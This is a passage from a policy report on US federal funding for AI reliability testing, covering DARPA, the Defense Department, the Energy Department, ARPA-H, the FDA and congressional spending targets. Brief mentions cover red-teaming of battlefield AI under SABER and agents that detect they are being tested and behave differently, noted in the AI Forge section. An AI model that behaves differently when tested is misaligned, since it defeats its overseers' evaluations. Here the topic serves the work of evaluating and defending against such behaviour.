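
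Kitware, a software company, has a $3.7 million contract to lead testing. According to Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025), its toolkit will check the theories on current, full-scale models and generate unusually difficult problems unlike those in existing data sets. The company has also proposed "evaluation cards", which record what a developer claims about a system and the conditions under which the claim should hold. The cards would make it harder for a theory team to explain away a bad result by changing its claim.

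The $3.7 million for testing in DARPA's AIQ programme is about a third of CAISI's annual budget. AIQ's total cost is higher, because DARPA is also paying a large number of theory teams.

DARPA planned two phases of 18 months each. The first covers specific problems and classes of problems, and the second covers combinations of classes and the choice of model design. Applicants had to budget for a start in January 2025, but the work probably began some months later. Shafto reviewed progress "after one year" in a talk at a machine-learning conference in summer 2026. In the abstract, *Combining theory and benchmarks*, he writes that there is "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment". He mentions promising avenues but gives no scores against the 5% goal.

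AIQ will probably be a partial success. Useful guarantees seem much more likely for narrow tasks with well-defined inputs than for a general-purpose agent.

### Attacking battlefield systems under realistic conditions

GARD's researchers worked mostly with digital images and staged physical scenes. Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), which DARPA opened to proposals in March 2025, is meant to test whether attacks on AI systems work in the field. In a laboratory, an attacker can often control all the data and inspect the model. Neither is likely in a battle, where dust, distance and movement could also spoil an attack.

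DARPA's *SABER* page describes the security risks of military AI as "largely unknown", because nobody has demonstrated the theoretical attacks in operational settings. DARPA wants to build an AI red team that can serve as a model for others, with the tools and skills to assess autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that the military could deploy within one to three years. It also wants a process that the Defense Department can keep using after the programme ends.

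Either result would be useful. If the attacks work, the military has to fix the systems or limit their use. If most of them fail outside the laboratory, it can spend less on defences against them and more on ordinary problems, such as sensors that perform badly in fog. But if one red team fails, that is only weak evidence that a better-funded enemy would fail too.

DARPA's SABER programme focuses on discriminative AI, which sorts inputs into categories, for example by deciding whether an object is a truck. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), DARPA told applicants that the programme's exercises would not cover language models. Its scope does include attacks on the computer that runs the model, which is realistic because an enemy would probably not care whether it defeated the model or the computer.

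### AI Forge

AI Forge, DARPA's joint programme with NSF, is meant to fund fast-paced university projects. In June, DARPA published a notice, *AI Forge Program* (2026), asking universities to describe the AI research they could contribute.

Universities seem interested, as DARPA's *AI Forge* page reports nearly 130 responses to the notice. The first round of proposals has since closed, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*.

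One of its 15 research problems is about evaluation. In its guide for applicants, *AI Forge* (2026), DARPA argues that fixed benchmarks do not credibly predict how AI agents will perform in real use. A capable agent may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. DARPA wants tests in which the evaluator intervenes, for instance by cutting off a source of data halfway through a task to see whether the agent notices.

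Another problem concerns failures that appear only after a long series of actions. The researchers would have to find the cause without seeing inside the model, which most government buyers can't do either. A third problem is how to judge scientific work by AI systems that know more than the people checking it. The evaluators may need help from AI, which would then have to be tested as well.

DARPA justifies the programme partly by arguing that these problems lack an immediate commercial payoff. That is convincing for some of them, such as keeping an agent from leaking information between classification levels, but less so for keeping agents within their permissions, which banks and hospitals also want.

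### Testing what the military means to use

The Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, set up its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in 2022 by merging several data and AI offices. The office writes guidance on testing AI and supplies software that programme staff can use to check a model. In August 2025 the Department placed the office under the official in charge of research and engineering.

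In one of its trials, more than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three language models on two tasks, summarising medical notes and answering medical questions. The office reported in January 2025 that they had found more than 800 possible weaknesses and biases. This count helps to show what can go wrong, but it isn't a failure rate, because the participants were looking for problems and the count doesn't account for how many conversations they had with the models.

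Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. The office oversees tests in which ordinary troops use a system under realistic conditions, and reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. A major weapon can't go into full production until the director has reported on whether it is effective.

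In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work, and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. The office's defenders said it would no longer have enough people to supervise the programmes on its list. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless.

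The cuts have some merit, because the services have their own test organisations and a second layer of review can delay equipment that troops need. Delay is a particular problem for AI, because a model may be out of date by the time a long test ends. An office designed to evaluate equipment such as tanks before mass production may also be poorly suited to software that changes every month.

Many people who work on AI testing think the case against the cuts is stronger, mainly because a service's testers work for the organisation that wants the system. Even honest testers may face pressure over what to test and when to stop. AI also makes experienced testers more necessary, because each update can change a system's behaviour in ways its developers did not intend. The promised saving equals about 0.15% of the $203 billion that the Senate's FY2027 defence bill would spend on research, development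 and testing. There is no good public evidence on whether the cuts have let faulty AI into service.

### The FY2027 defence bills

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year to set defence policy and authorize the Department's spending. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text for FY2027 on 8 December 2026, after the House passed its version in July. The text becomes law only if both chambers pass it and the president signs it.

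Several sections of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) concern testing in general. One covers the operational test office's deputy directors and access to its annual reports, which suggests that Congress is still interested in the office after the cuts. Another covers DARPA's special authority to hire scientists and engineers. A third revises the alternative pathway for testing new military capabilities that Congress created in the FY2026 act. The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* lists that pathway among the FY2026 act's reforms.

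The negotiated text also includes a catalogue of test facilities and regional test hubs. In the version a House subcommittee wrote in May, the catalogue would cover government, university and company sites, and the Department would have 180 days to set it up. A small company with a new drone could then find a suitable test range without knowing the right official.

Another section sets up a pilot of automated tools for protecting the data in AI systems. A House amendment in the Armed Services Committee's *FY27 CITI En Bloc 1* proposes a similar pilot, lasting three years, for the Army. This is security work and would reveal little about how often the AI gives wrong answers.

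The May text in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* went further on AI. These three provisions show what the subcommittee wanted, but they may not become law because negotiators can rewrite or drop House provisions.

The proposal most useful for evaluation science would create a programme for reporting AI incidents. It would cover actual harm, near misses, systems that act outside their approved limits, and serious losses of reliability in realistic conditions. Staff and contractors could report in good faith without punishment. In the most serious cases, the Department would have to confirm that a fix was in place before it continued using the system.

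Such reports could show whether tests had predicted real failures, which evaluators rarely learn. But the subcommittee asked for annual counts of incidents without asking how much the systems were used, so ten incidents in 1,000 missions would look the same as ten in a million. The Department could easily collect hours of use as well, which would make the counts far more useful.

Under the next proposal, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would aim to make new AI systems available on the Department's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. The systems would go through security checks and red-teaming (deliberate attacks to find weaknesses), and all existing rules on testing would still apply. The office would have to measure how long approval takes but not how many faults the checks missed, so the easiest way to look successful would be to test less. A month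 is enough time for automated tests and a good red-teaming exercise, but not for much experience with ordinary users.

The last proposal would give the Department a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons and extend it to AI that helps choose targets or recommends an attack. Testing would have to match the risk of the mission. The subcommittee also wanted a way to put systems back into use quickly after their software or data changed. The Department would tell Congress twice a year, until the end of 2032, which systems it had approved, restricted or suspended.

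Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, compared the House and Senate versions in July and found the House generally friendlier to industry. She also found members in both chambers worried that the Pentagon was not using the flexibility Congress had already given it. That is a reason for some caution about new test pathways, which will change little if the Pentagon does not use them.

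The Senate's spending bill gives less detail on AI testing. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* summary divides the money mostly by weapon and armed service, with $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, and gives no headline figure for AI testing. Much of the testing falls within the budgets for particular weapons, where an AI component may be one small item among many. The committee's draft, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), is dated 15 November, and the Department is running on stopgap funding in the meantime.

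A tenth of one percent of the $203 billion would be $203 million, more than three times NIST's whole AI budget. The Department can therefore afford a lot of evaluation without asking Congress for a special programme. It also has more freedom than NIST to move money. For FY2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee set the threshold for reprogramming defence research funds at $15 million, while NIST has to notify the committees of shifts above a threshold of $500,000 or less. A defence official could often start or end a modest AI testing project without Congress noticing.

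### What the public can still read

Most details of how intelligence agencies fund this research are classified. The government publishes the total national intelligence budget but not IARPA's share, so outsiders cannot tell how much IARPA spends on AI reliability. IARPA publishes many of its calls for proposals, and its researchers often publish papers, so the public can learn what research it sought and sometimes the results, but seldom the cost.

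The Defense Department is more open. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) lists the department's unclassified research budget line by line, including the lines for DARPA and operational testing. Separate justification books explain what each line pays for. The department's *Overview* directs readers to a public website with these documents and earlier budgets. Classified programmes appear, if at all, as sums with little or no description.

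Some AI spending is hard to trace even though it isn't secret. In FY2026 DARPA moved several kinds of basic research into a new budget line, for which it requested $360.5 million. HigherGov's *Emerging Opportunities* page shows that the line covers AI assurance as well as microchips, new materials and battlefield medicine. The line shows zero funding before FY2026 because DARPA budgeted the earlier work under other names. Anyone who wants a trend has to match the projects by hand using older budget justification books.

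Test results are the biggest gap in the public record. The military has good reason to keep secret the conditions in which a weapon's AI fails, since an enemy could create them. The operational test office has put some material into restricted editions of its annual report, which go to Congress but not to the public. Other government testers with the right clearances can learn from those failures, but university researchers developing better tests usually have to rely on civilian systems, old data sets and whatever the contractors choose to announce.

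## How energy and health agencies fund AI testing in their own fields

The Energy Department maintains the country's nuclear weapons and funds research on the power grid. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell. Both need to know whether AI works in their own fields, and have expertise that a general testing centre such as CAISI lacks. They fund much of their AI testing through larger programmes, so the amounts are hard to find.

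### What the energy laboratories can test

The Energy Department's 17 national laboratories employ more than 40,000 scientists and other researchers, according to the *Department of Energy AI Act*, a 2024 Senate bill. The laboratories run some of the world's fastest computers, including Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne. A laboratory that can run a model on its own machines doesn't have to send sensitive questions to an outside company. The department also contributes to NSF's pilot of shared computing for researchers.

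Secrecy matters most in AI testing when the subject is nuclear weapons. A tester has to know the right answer to judge how dangerous a model's answer is, and much of the relevant knowledge is classified. A good list of test questions may be classified too, because it would show a weapon builder which problems matter. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, has staff who can write the questions and grade the answers.

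In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Energy Department to develop tools and testbeds for judging whether AI could contribute to nuclear, chemical or biological threats, or endanger energy infrastructure. A year later the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, formed a testing taskforce with several agencies, including the department and ten of its laboratories. That cooperation has continued since Biden's order ended, and bills in Congress would make some of the department's testing mandatory.

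NNSA has also worked directly with Anthropic. It tested the company's models for nuclear risks, and the two then developed a classifier, a program that sorts harmful nuclear conversations from harmless ones. Anthropic wrote artificial conversations based on warning signs NNSA could share, so the company didn't need the classified material and the government didn't need to read customers' chats.

Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the classifier had caught about 95% of the harmful prompts in an early test and flagged none of the harmless ones. The test used only a few hundred prompts. If 150 of them were harmless, a false-alarm rate of up to 2% would still be consistent with the result. At 2%, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would wrongly flag 20,000 of them. The result was promising but didn't establish how well the classifier would work in use.

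The laboratories can also test physical systems. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026) lists an emulator of energy systems at the National Laboratory of the Rockies among its computing resources. Engineers could use such an emulator to let an AI agent manage a simulated grid, then cut a transmission line and see how the agent responds, without risking a real blackout.

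In 2025, Argonne researchers proposed testing AI scientific assistants by combining exam-style questions with controlled research tasks and long-term observation of scientists using the models. Observation is slow and hard to repeat, but it can reveal problems that exam questions miss, such as a model that stops applying its assumptions halfway through an analysis.

### How the Genesis Mission is funded

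The Energy Department's largest AI effort, the Genesis Mission, uses AI for research. President Trump launched it in November 2025 to double the productivity of American science within a decade. His order provided no money (Zhang 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). In the July 2025 budget law, Congress had already given the department $150 million to prepare scientific data and begin building AI models, and NNSA $115 million to speed up its work with AI.

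The $150 million was also meant for work beyond the American Science Cloud, a shared system that gives researchers data, AI models and computing power. In December 2025 the department awarded $40 million to the cloud and $30 million to a consortium developing scientific AI models. Both awards were part of a $320 million package funded by the budget law and other appropriations. Zhang notes that the package seemed to include some earlier plans, since the department had opened some of the competitions in 2024. According to ETO AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 50404* (2025), the $150 million was available only until 30 September 2026, so the department can no longer commit any money that was left.

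In March 2026 the Department of Energy invited research teams to compete for another $293 million. Phase I projects would receive $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months, and Phase II projects would receive $6 million to $15 million over three years. In July it selected 278 projects, including 168 led by universities and 87 led by national laboratories, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The largest is a $60 million project to use AI in building and running nuclear facilities.

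The Department of Energy added 12 Phase II awards in October, worth a total of $159 million. Its announcement, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), describes projects on subjects including fusion, enzymes and particle accelerators. The average award is about $13 million, more than CAISI's annual budget, though each team has three years to spend it.

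In July 2026, the White House announced a much larger sum: more than $5 billion in commitments from over 15 agencies. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies and that total federal research funding would fall in 2027, according to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026). At least part of the $5 billion is therefore existing research funding put to a new use.

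Some of the $5 billion also depends on future appropriations. The American Institute of Physics reported that the Defense Department planned to contribute over $200 million from FY2026 and over $1.3 billion from FY2027. Congress had not passed the FY2027 defense appropriation in July and still has not, so about a quarter of the $5 billion was planned money that the department did not yet have.

Darío Gil, who leads the mission, has rejected reports that his office is diverting other research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The disagreement may partly be about how projects are labeled. A physics project that already used AI can become part of Genesis without taking money from other projects, but an agency with a shrinking budget has to cut something to start a new AI project.

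Companies and other partners had separately pledged more than $800 million by July, and *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported a figure of $2.4 billion in October. Much of this is access to AI models and computing rather than cash, and none of it is federal spending. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the contributors, which raises the same possible conflict of interest as companies' donations to NSF's computing pilot.

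### How much of the Genesis money pays for testing

The public documents do not show how much of the Genesis money is for AI reliability or evaluation. The amounts below overlap, so they can't be added together.

| Funding | Amount | Main purpose | Amount set aside for testing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 budget law, Energy Department | $150 million | Scientific data, AI models and the science cloud | None stated |
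| December 2025 awards | Over $320 million | Cloud, models, robotics and scientific AI | None stated |
| March 2026 competition | $293 million | AI for science and energy | None stated |
| July 2026 commitments | Over $5 billion | AI for science across the government | None stated |

The December awards include 37 projects meant to produce AI that is "robust, reliable, and rigorously validated" for science, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025). After the cloud and the models consortium, about $250 million of the package was left for these projects and 14 in robotics. The 37 projects could have received at most that amount, and the share for validation must be smaller because they also prepare data and build models.

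The models consortium has one team for model evaluation and another for safety and security. The department's slides don't list the teams' budgets, but the consortium's award was $30 million and it has several other teams. If these two teams received a fifth of the award, they would have $6 million between them.

The March competition covered 21 topics, and none was mainly about how to test AI. The nearest were a topic on cybersecurity for scientific AI and part of the power-grid topic, on how AI might increase or reduce the uncertainty in planning models. The Department of Energy's call for applications, *The Genesis Mission* (2026), required teams working on grid modelling or operations to include a utility or another electricity-sector organisation that could supply real data, and to make at least 20% of their work a demonstration. These are good conditions for a realistic test of AI,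 even though the department described the projects as grid research.

Every Phase I team also has to measure its "AI advantage", meaning how much AI improves the research. If a laboratory normally finds four useful materials in 100 experiments, but finds 12 when an AI chooses the experiments, the AI has tripled the success rate. This comparison doesn't show how often the AI misreads an instrument, or whether it would work on another class of materials.

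The teams also have a reason to report a large advantage, because a successful Phase I project can compete for a Phase II award of up to $15 million. The department decides after about six months whether a team may compete. A fairer test would have someone outside the team choose some of the experiments and compare the results.

The $5 billion announcement is even less specific about evaluation. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes 18 challenges, from childhood cancer to quantum computers, and none is about testing AI. Where it mentions testing, AI is usually the tool, for example in certifying weapon components. The department would need to know that such an AI was reliable before using it to help certify a nuclear weapon, so some of the money will presumably pay for checking it. The announcement doesn't divide the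 $5 billion by agency or purpose, so readers can't work out how much.

Gil told Congress in December 2025 that he would judge Genesis by its computing capacity, its data, the problem-solving ability of its models and whether scientists used them. Measuring the models' error rate would also be useful, because scientists may adopt a fast model that is wrong one time in 50 and then spend months following up its mistakes.

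### How a medical tool loses accuracy

A medical AI tool can get worse without anyone changing the software. Suppose a hospital uses one to find pneumonia on chest X-rays. The tool catches 95% of cases in patients under 65 but only 75% in older patients, whose other lung problems make the images harder to read. The share of all cases it catches, called its sensitivity, is

S = w × 0.95 + (1 − w) × 0.75,

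where w is the proportion of pneumonia patients who are under 65. If w is 80% when the hospital starts using the tool, S is 91%. If a nearby hospital for older people then closes and w falls to 40%, S falls to 83%. Out of 1,000 pneumonia patients, the tool now misses 170 instead of 90.

The hospital may take a while to notice the drop in sensitivity. Suppose it confirms 50 pneumonia cases a month, and the tool caught 42 of them in the first month after the change. The 95% Wilson interval for the tool's sensitivity is 71.5% to 91.7%, which includes the earlier 91%, so the tool might still be as good as before. If it catches 84 of 100 cases over two months, the interval is 75.6% to 89.9%, which excludes 91%. A small clinic might need a year to collect 100 cases.

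Undiagnosed cases can hide the fall in sensitivity. Doctors may not order further tests for a patient whose X-ray the tool has called normal. If they discover only half of the 170 missed cases, the hospital will record 830 cases caught and 85 missed, for an apparent sensitivity of 90.7%, close to the 91% in the original study.

The hospital could find the problem sooner by watching patients' ages, because it knows those immediately. But many changes in a hospital's patients don't affect accuracy, and staff who get a warning about each change will soon ignore the warnings. Someone still has to check a sample of diagnoses.

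In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, because the pandemic had changed its patients so much that the program was giving false alerts. Those alerts made the problem obvious, but it is harder to notice when a tool starts giving too few.

### ARPA-H's attempt to detect the problem

The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), the health department's counterpart to DARPA, has a programme called PRECISE-AI on clinical AI models that lose accuracy after deployment. ARPA-H's *PRECISE-AI* states that no clinical AI model currently gets regular accuracy tests while in use, and that hospitals mostly rely on doctors to notice when something is wrong. A model can become less accurate when the patients change, or when the hospital gets a new scanner or updates its computer system.

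The programme has five parts. Some teams combine the available medical evidence to estimate each patient's true diagnosis, which would help with the missed pneumonia cases above. Others build software that monitors the AI tool, finds the reason for any decline in its performance and corrects the problem. A third group works on how to tell doctors when the tool is uncertain, and a fourth works on sharing data between hospitals. An independent team checks everyone's results.

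ARPA-H measures how long the monitoring software takes to raise a correct alarm after a change harms performance. The *PRECISE-AI Frequently Asked Questions* lets the monitoring teams define what counts as a decline for each medical use. This is sensible because missing a cancer and misjudging a bone's age have very different consequences. However, a team could also make its task easier by ignoring small declines, so the independent checkers should review the definitions as well as the results.

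Automatic correction is the riskiest part. ARPA-H wants software that can repair a tool without human oversight, which would help hospitals that have no AI specialists. But a correction based on incomplete diagnoses could make the tool worse. If the hospital's records understated how often older patients had pneumonia, the corrected tool might miss even more of those cases.

ARPA-H told applicants to its PRECISE-AI programme to assume a start in July 2025. It has closed the competition, but the programme page does not list a total budget, winning teams or results. The University of Pennsylvania has a $7 million ARPA-H award for transparent medical AI, according to Penn Engineering's *AI Meets Medicine*, but the university does not describe the award as part of PRECISE-AI.

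The agency has been more open about the cost of two programmes that build medical AI. One will spend up to $98.5 million over four and a half years on tools for diagnosing rare diseases. In September 2026, the other, ADVOCATE, received four-year funding of $62.7 million to develop an AI agent for heart patients and a second AI to supervise it.

Work on the supervising AI is partly reliability research. If the first agent made 1,000 serious errors in 100,000 consultations and the supervisor caught 90%, 100 would remain. The supervisor might catch far fewer if both systems had learned from similar data, because they could make the same mistakes. Testers should measure how often both fail on the same patient.

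### What the FDA's own researchers do

Manufacturers run most tests of medical devices and send the results to the FDA. The agency's Office of Science and Engineering Laboratories studies how to make those tests better and publishes software and data that manufacturers can use.

FDA researchers use artificial patients to evaluate medical imaging and AI. In a 2018 study, they used computer models of nearly 3,000 women to compare two kinds of breast X-ray, and reached the same conclusion as a clinical trial with 400 real women. They later tested AI on artificial mammograms made with similar models and found that it performed worse on denser breasts.

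Artificial patients are especially useful for evaluation because researchers know exactly where they put each tumour. They can also change one thing at a time, such as the radiation dose, without exposing anybody. But artificial patients can vary only in ways their designers thought of, so a tool that passes still needs testing on real patients.

FDA researchers have also studied what happens when a company tests every update on the same patients. Suppose a useless update has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a company tests 20 such updates and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Using new patients for each test would avoid this, but collecting their data is expensive, so the researchers looked for ways to reuse test data safely.

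The work directly affects regulation. In December 2024 the FDA issued guidance on how manufacturers can get permission in advance for specified changes to an AI device if they explain how they will test them. The self-correcting tools that ARPA-H wants would need this kind of advance permission. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure AI devices' performance in use, which suggests it had not settled on a method.

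The FDA pays for this research as part of its medical-device work, so its cost is hard to separate from the cost of other laboratory studies. The benefits are also hard to measure in dollars. A free set of artificial mammograms might save a small company a lot of money, or reveal a fault that nobody would otherwise have found.

### Where agencies overlap and what they miss

Specialists can tell whether an answer is right and how much a mistake would matter. In its biology test of GLM-5.2, CAISI did not check whether the answers were accurate. An expert with the right knowledge and clearance could tell a dangerous answer from one that is confident but wrong. In medicine, a test with real patients and doctors can show whether a tool improves treatment.

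The results of field-specific tests apply narrowly, though. A tool that detects pneumonia well may be useless for finding tumours, and results from one hospital may not hold at another. General tests are also cheaper and quicker, so they are a reasonable way to choose which models specialists should test.

Some of the Energy Department's work may overlap with NIST's. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation includes quantum science and genomics, and the Energy Department, which has its own evaluation team, funds AI for quantum science and biology. Gil told Congress that his department would avoid duplicating work at NIST, NSF and the Defense Department. A second test of the same model can be useful if it uses different questions, but paying two groups to build nearly identical tests would waste money.

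Testing of general-purpose chatbots is a bigger gap. The FDA reviews software that companies intend for a medical purpose, which generally excludes these chatbots even though they answer health questions. CAISI concentrates on security, and the Defense Department's trial with clinicians did not measure failure rates.

Energy and health researchers could also share more methods with each other. A model that learned from past electricity demand can lose accuracy when a large data centre opens, much as the pneumonia tool did when the hospital's patients became older. PRECISE-AI plans to make its monitoring tools open source, according to SAM Daily (2024), so grid engineers could adapt them. Congress is poorly placed to encourage such sharing because it funds the Energy Department, ARPA-H and the FDA through three spending bills, each written by a different subcommittee.

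## Laws and bills that set targets for AI research spending

Congress has several times set targets for federal spending on AI research, and has usually provided less. A 2020 law authorized five-year sums for AI at NIST, NSF and the Energy Department. A 2022 law authorized much larger totals for the science agencies, and in 2024 four senators adopted a target of $32 billion a year. None of these figures was an appropriation, and none reserved a share for reliability or evaluation.

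### The National AI Initiative Act of 2020

The act became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill. It authorized about $6.3 billion over five years for the three agencies. The amounts below, in millions of dollars, come from the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020) and, for NIST, from that agency's own chapter of the Code.

| | FY2021 | FY2022 | FY2023 | FY2024 | FY2025 | Total |
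|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | 64.0 | 70.4 | 77.4 | 85.2 | 93.7 | 390.7 |
| NSF | 868.0 | 911.4 | 957.0 | 1,004.8 | 1,055.1 | 4,796.3 |
| Energy Department | 200.0 | 214.0 | 229.0 | 245.0 | 262.2 | 1,150.1 |

The targets grow by 10% a year for NIST, 5% for NSF and 7% for the Energy Department. Congress evidently picked a starting figure for each agency and compounded it. It did not change NIST's targets after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, although the agency then had much more to measure.

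Congress required NIST to advance standards and methods for AI, and to support a framework for reducing AI's risks and guidelines for detecting bias. But it only permitted NIST's director to support measurement research, such as work on benchmarks for accuracy or on whether a system can withstand unexpected inputs. NIST does evaluation science anyway because measurement is its main business, but an official could cut most of that work without violating the act.

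Congress gave the other two agencies broad directions. NSF has to support AI research, including fields that contribute to trustworthy systems. The Energy Department has to improve the reliability of the AI methods it uses and fund seven kinds of research, from large simulations to computer hardware. One of the seven is trustworthy AI, which covers safety, robustness and ways of explaining an algorithm's results. Congress set no minimum for any of the seven, so the department could have spent almost all the money on simulations and hardware and still complied.

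Some of the smaller provisions suit evaluation research better. The national AI institutes can use their awards to build testbeds for trying out systems before they go into service. Congress also recognized that ordinary NSF grants are slow, so it told the agency to experiment for five years with short applications and internal review in fast-moving subjects, starting with AI. The director can continue the approach if the experiment works.

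An interagency committee must propose a coordinated AI budget every year and report to Congress on what the main departments spend. The law doesn't specifically require a figure for spending on testing or reliability, which is one reason nobody can look one up.

The law authorizes specific sums only through FY2025, although the initiative runs until the start of 2031. NIST and NSF can still receive money for AI, because Congress often funds programmes whose authorizations have expired. But the law no longer sets an amount to compare appropriations with.

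### The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022

The CHIPS and Science Act is best known for appropriating about $52 billion for the semiconductor industry. Most of its science provisions only authorized spending.

Its AI provisions build on the 2020 act. The U.S. Code's *Artificial intelligence* (2022) directs NIST to keep supporting standards for safe and trustworthy AI, and lists reliability and robustness among the qualities those standards should improve. According to ETO AGORA's summary, another provision calls for regular testing to improve biometric identification, and NIST had already tested face recognition for years. Congress also let NIST set up testbeds, including virtual ones, to study the conditions in which AI systems fail, malfunction or come under attack, but it did not raise the sums it had authorized for NIST's AI duties in 2020.

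Congress, by contrast, set very ambitious targets for NSF's total funding. The table compares them, in millions of dollars, with what the agency received. The figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026), except the FY2026 appropriation, which Congress passed later in the month the report was published.

| | Authorized | Appropriated | Share provided |
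|---|---|---|---|
| FY2023 | 11,897 | 9,877 | 83% |
| FY2024 | 15,647 | 9,060 | 58% |
| FY2025 | 16,707 | 9,060 | 54% |
| FY2026 | 17,832 | 8,750 | 49% |

The first row includes about $1 billion of supplemental money. Without it, the share would be 74%. The third row includes the $234 million for construction that President Trump cancelled. Over the four years, Congress provided about $25 billion less than it had authorized.

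NSF's newest directorate, which turns research into products, fell furthest behind its authorized funding. Congress authorized $3.35 billion for it in FY2024, and NSF planned to spend $618 million, or 18% of that. According to *CHIPS and Science*, an analysis by the Federation of American Scientists, the House and Senate bills for FY2024 would have left NSF as a whole nearly 40% below its authorized amount, but the Energy Department's Office of Science only 12% to 15% below.

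### The gap for AI

NIST's AI work has received roughly half of what Congress authorized. Congress authorized $77.4 million for FY2023, and the spending act gave NIST $35 million (45%) for AI research and measurement, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *Sweeping Appropriations Act of 2023 Makes Investments in AI*. In FY2025, NIST had $51.0 million of an authorized $93.7 million (54%). Its $56 million for FY2026 is less than the $64 million Congress authorized for FY2021, even before adjusting for inflation. The president's $73 million request for FY2027 exceeds the amount authorized for FY2022 but not the amount for FY2023.

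NSF seems to have come closer to its authorized funding for AI than for its budget as a whole, though its figures are hard to compare. It planned to spend $965 million on AI in FY2025, or 91% of the authorized sum, but the Congressional Research Service's figures imply only $636 million, or 63%, for FY2024. AI spending is unlikely to have really grown by half in a year when NSF's total budget didn't grow, so the agency probably changed which projects it counts as AI, a choice that can make a spending target easier to meet.

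Appropriations fall short of authorized amounts mainly because different committees set them. The House Science Committee can authorize another $9 billion for NSF without cutting any other agency's budget. To provide that money, appropriators would have to cut other agencies, and $9 billion is more than a third of NASA's funding in the Senate's FY2027 draft. Congress also capped total spending for FY2024 and FY2025, just as the authorized amounts for NSF rose most steeply. Stopgap spending laws widen the gap further.

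Congress has long authorized more money for NSF than it has appropriated. In 2002 it authorized increases that would have taken NSF to $9.8 billion in FY2007, but it appropriated $5.9 billion for that year. It passed two more such laws in 2007 and 2010 and fell short of those targets too. After inflation, NSF's appropriation was only $195 million larger in FY2025 than in FY2003.

Tight budgets explain NSF's shortfall better than the shortfall in NIST's AI funding. Giving NIST its full authorized amount for AI in FY2025 would have cost another $43 million, about half of one percent of NSF's budget. Congress could have appropriated that much if enough members had thought it important.

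NIST might not have spent a larger AI appropriation right away, since it committed only three-quarters of the one it had in FY2025. The case for giving NSF more money is stronger. Its director told Congress in 2021 that the agency was funding only half of the research that deserved support, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). A few extra teams could make a visible difference in a field as small as AI evaluation. Some critics of larger science budgets argue that past increases didn't produce more discoveries, which is a reasonable worry about science in general but weak evidence about a field this small.

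### The $32 billion target

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that Congress had created to advise on AI and defence, recommended doubling non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in FY2026. Spending had been just under $1 billion in FY2020, and the $32 billion figure comes from doubling $1 billion five times.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence argued in *Accelerating AI Innovation*, a chapter of its final report, that companies were steering AI towards commercial uses and a single technique, machine learning. It wanted the government to support research that companies might neglect, triple the number of national AI institutes, and give researchers outside the big companies access to computing power, data and testing facilities. It noted that $32 billion would bring AI funding close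 to that of biomedical research, for which the National Institutes of Health received $41 billion in 2020.

The comparison with medicine helps to show that the government could have afforded the sum, but AI researchers would have found the later doublings hard to spend well. A doctoral student takes about five years to train, so the number of researchers couldn't have doubled every year along with the budget. Much of the money would probably have gone to computers and higher pay for people already in the field. Some of that spending would have been useful, since evaluation researchers do run short of computing time.

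The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group revived the target in a policy roadmap published on 15 May 2024. Its members were the Democrats Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, and Martin Heinrich, and the Republicans Todd Young and Mike Rounds. They had held nine closed forums with more than 150 experts in the autumn of 2023. The four senators asked the Senate to reach at least $32 billion a year "as soon as possible" and to use emergency appropriations to fill the gap until then.

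The senators also broadened what the $32 billion covered, so it would have paid for less AI research. The commission had meant the figure to cover research and development, but the senators applied it to "AI innovation". Their list of priorities for the emergency money included local election offices, new computer systems for the officials who enforce export controls, and repairs to NIST's buildings.

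Testing and evaluation appear in several places in the roadmap. The senators wanted to fund:

- AI testing and evaluation infrastructure at NIST, together with the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called;
- testbeds and tools for evaluating models at the National Nuclear Security Administration;
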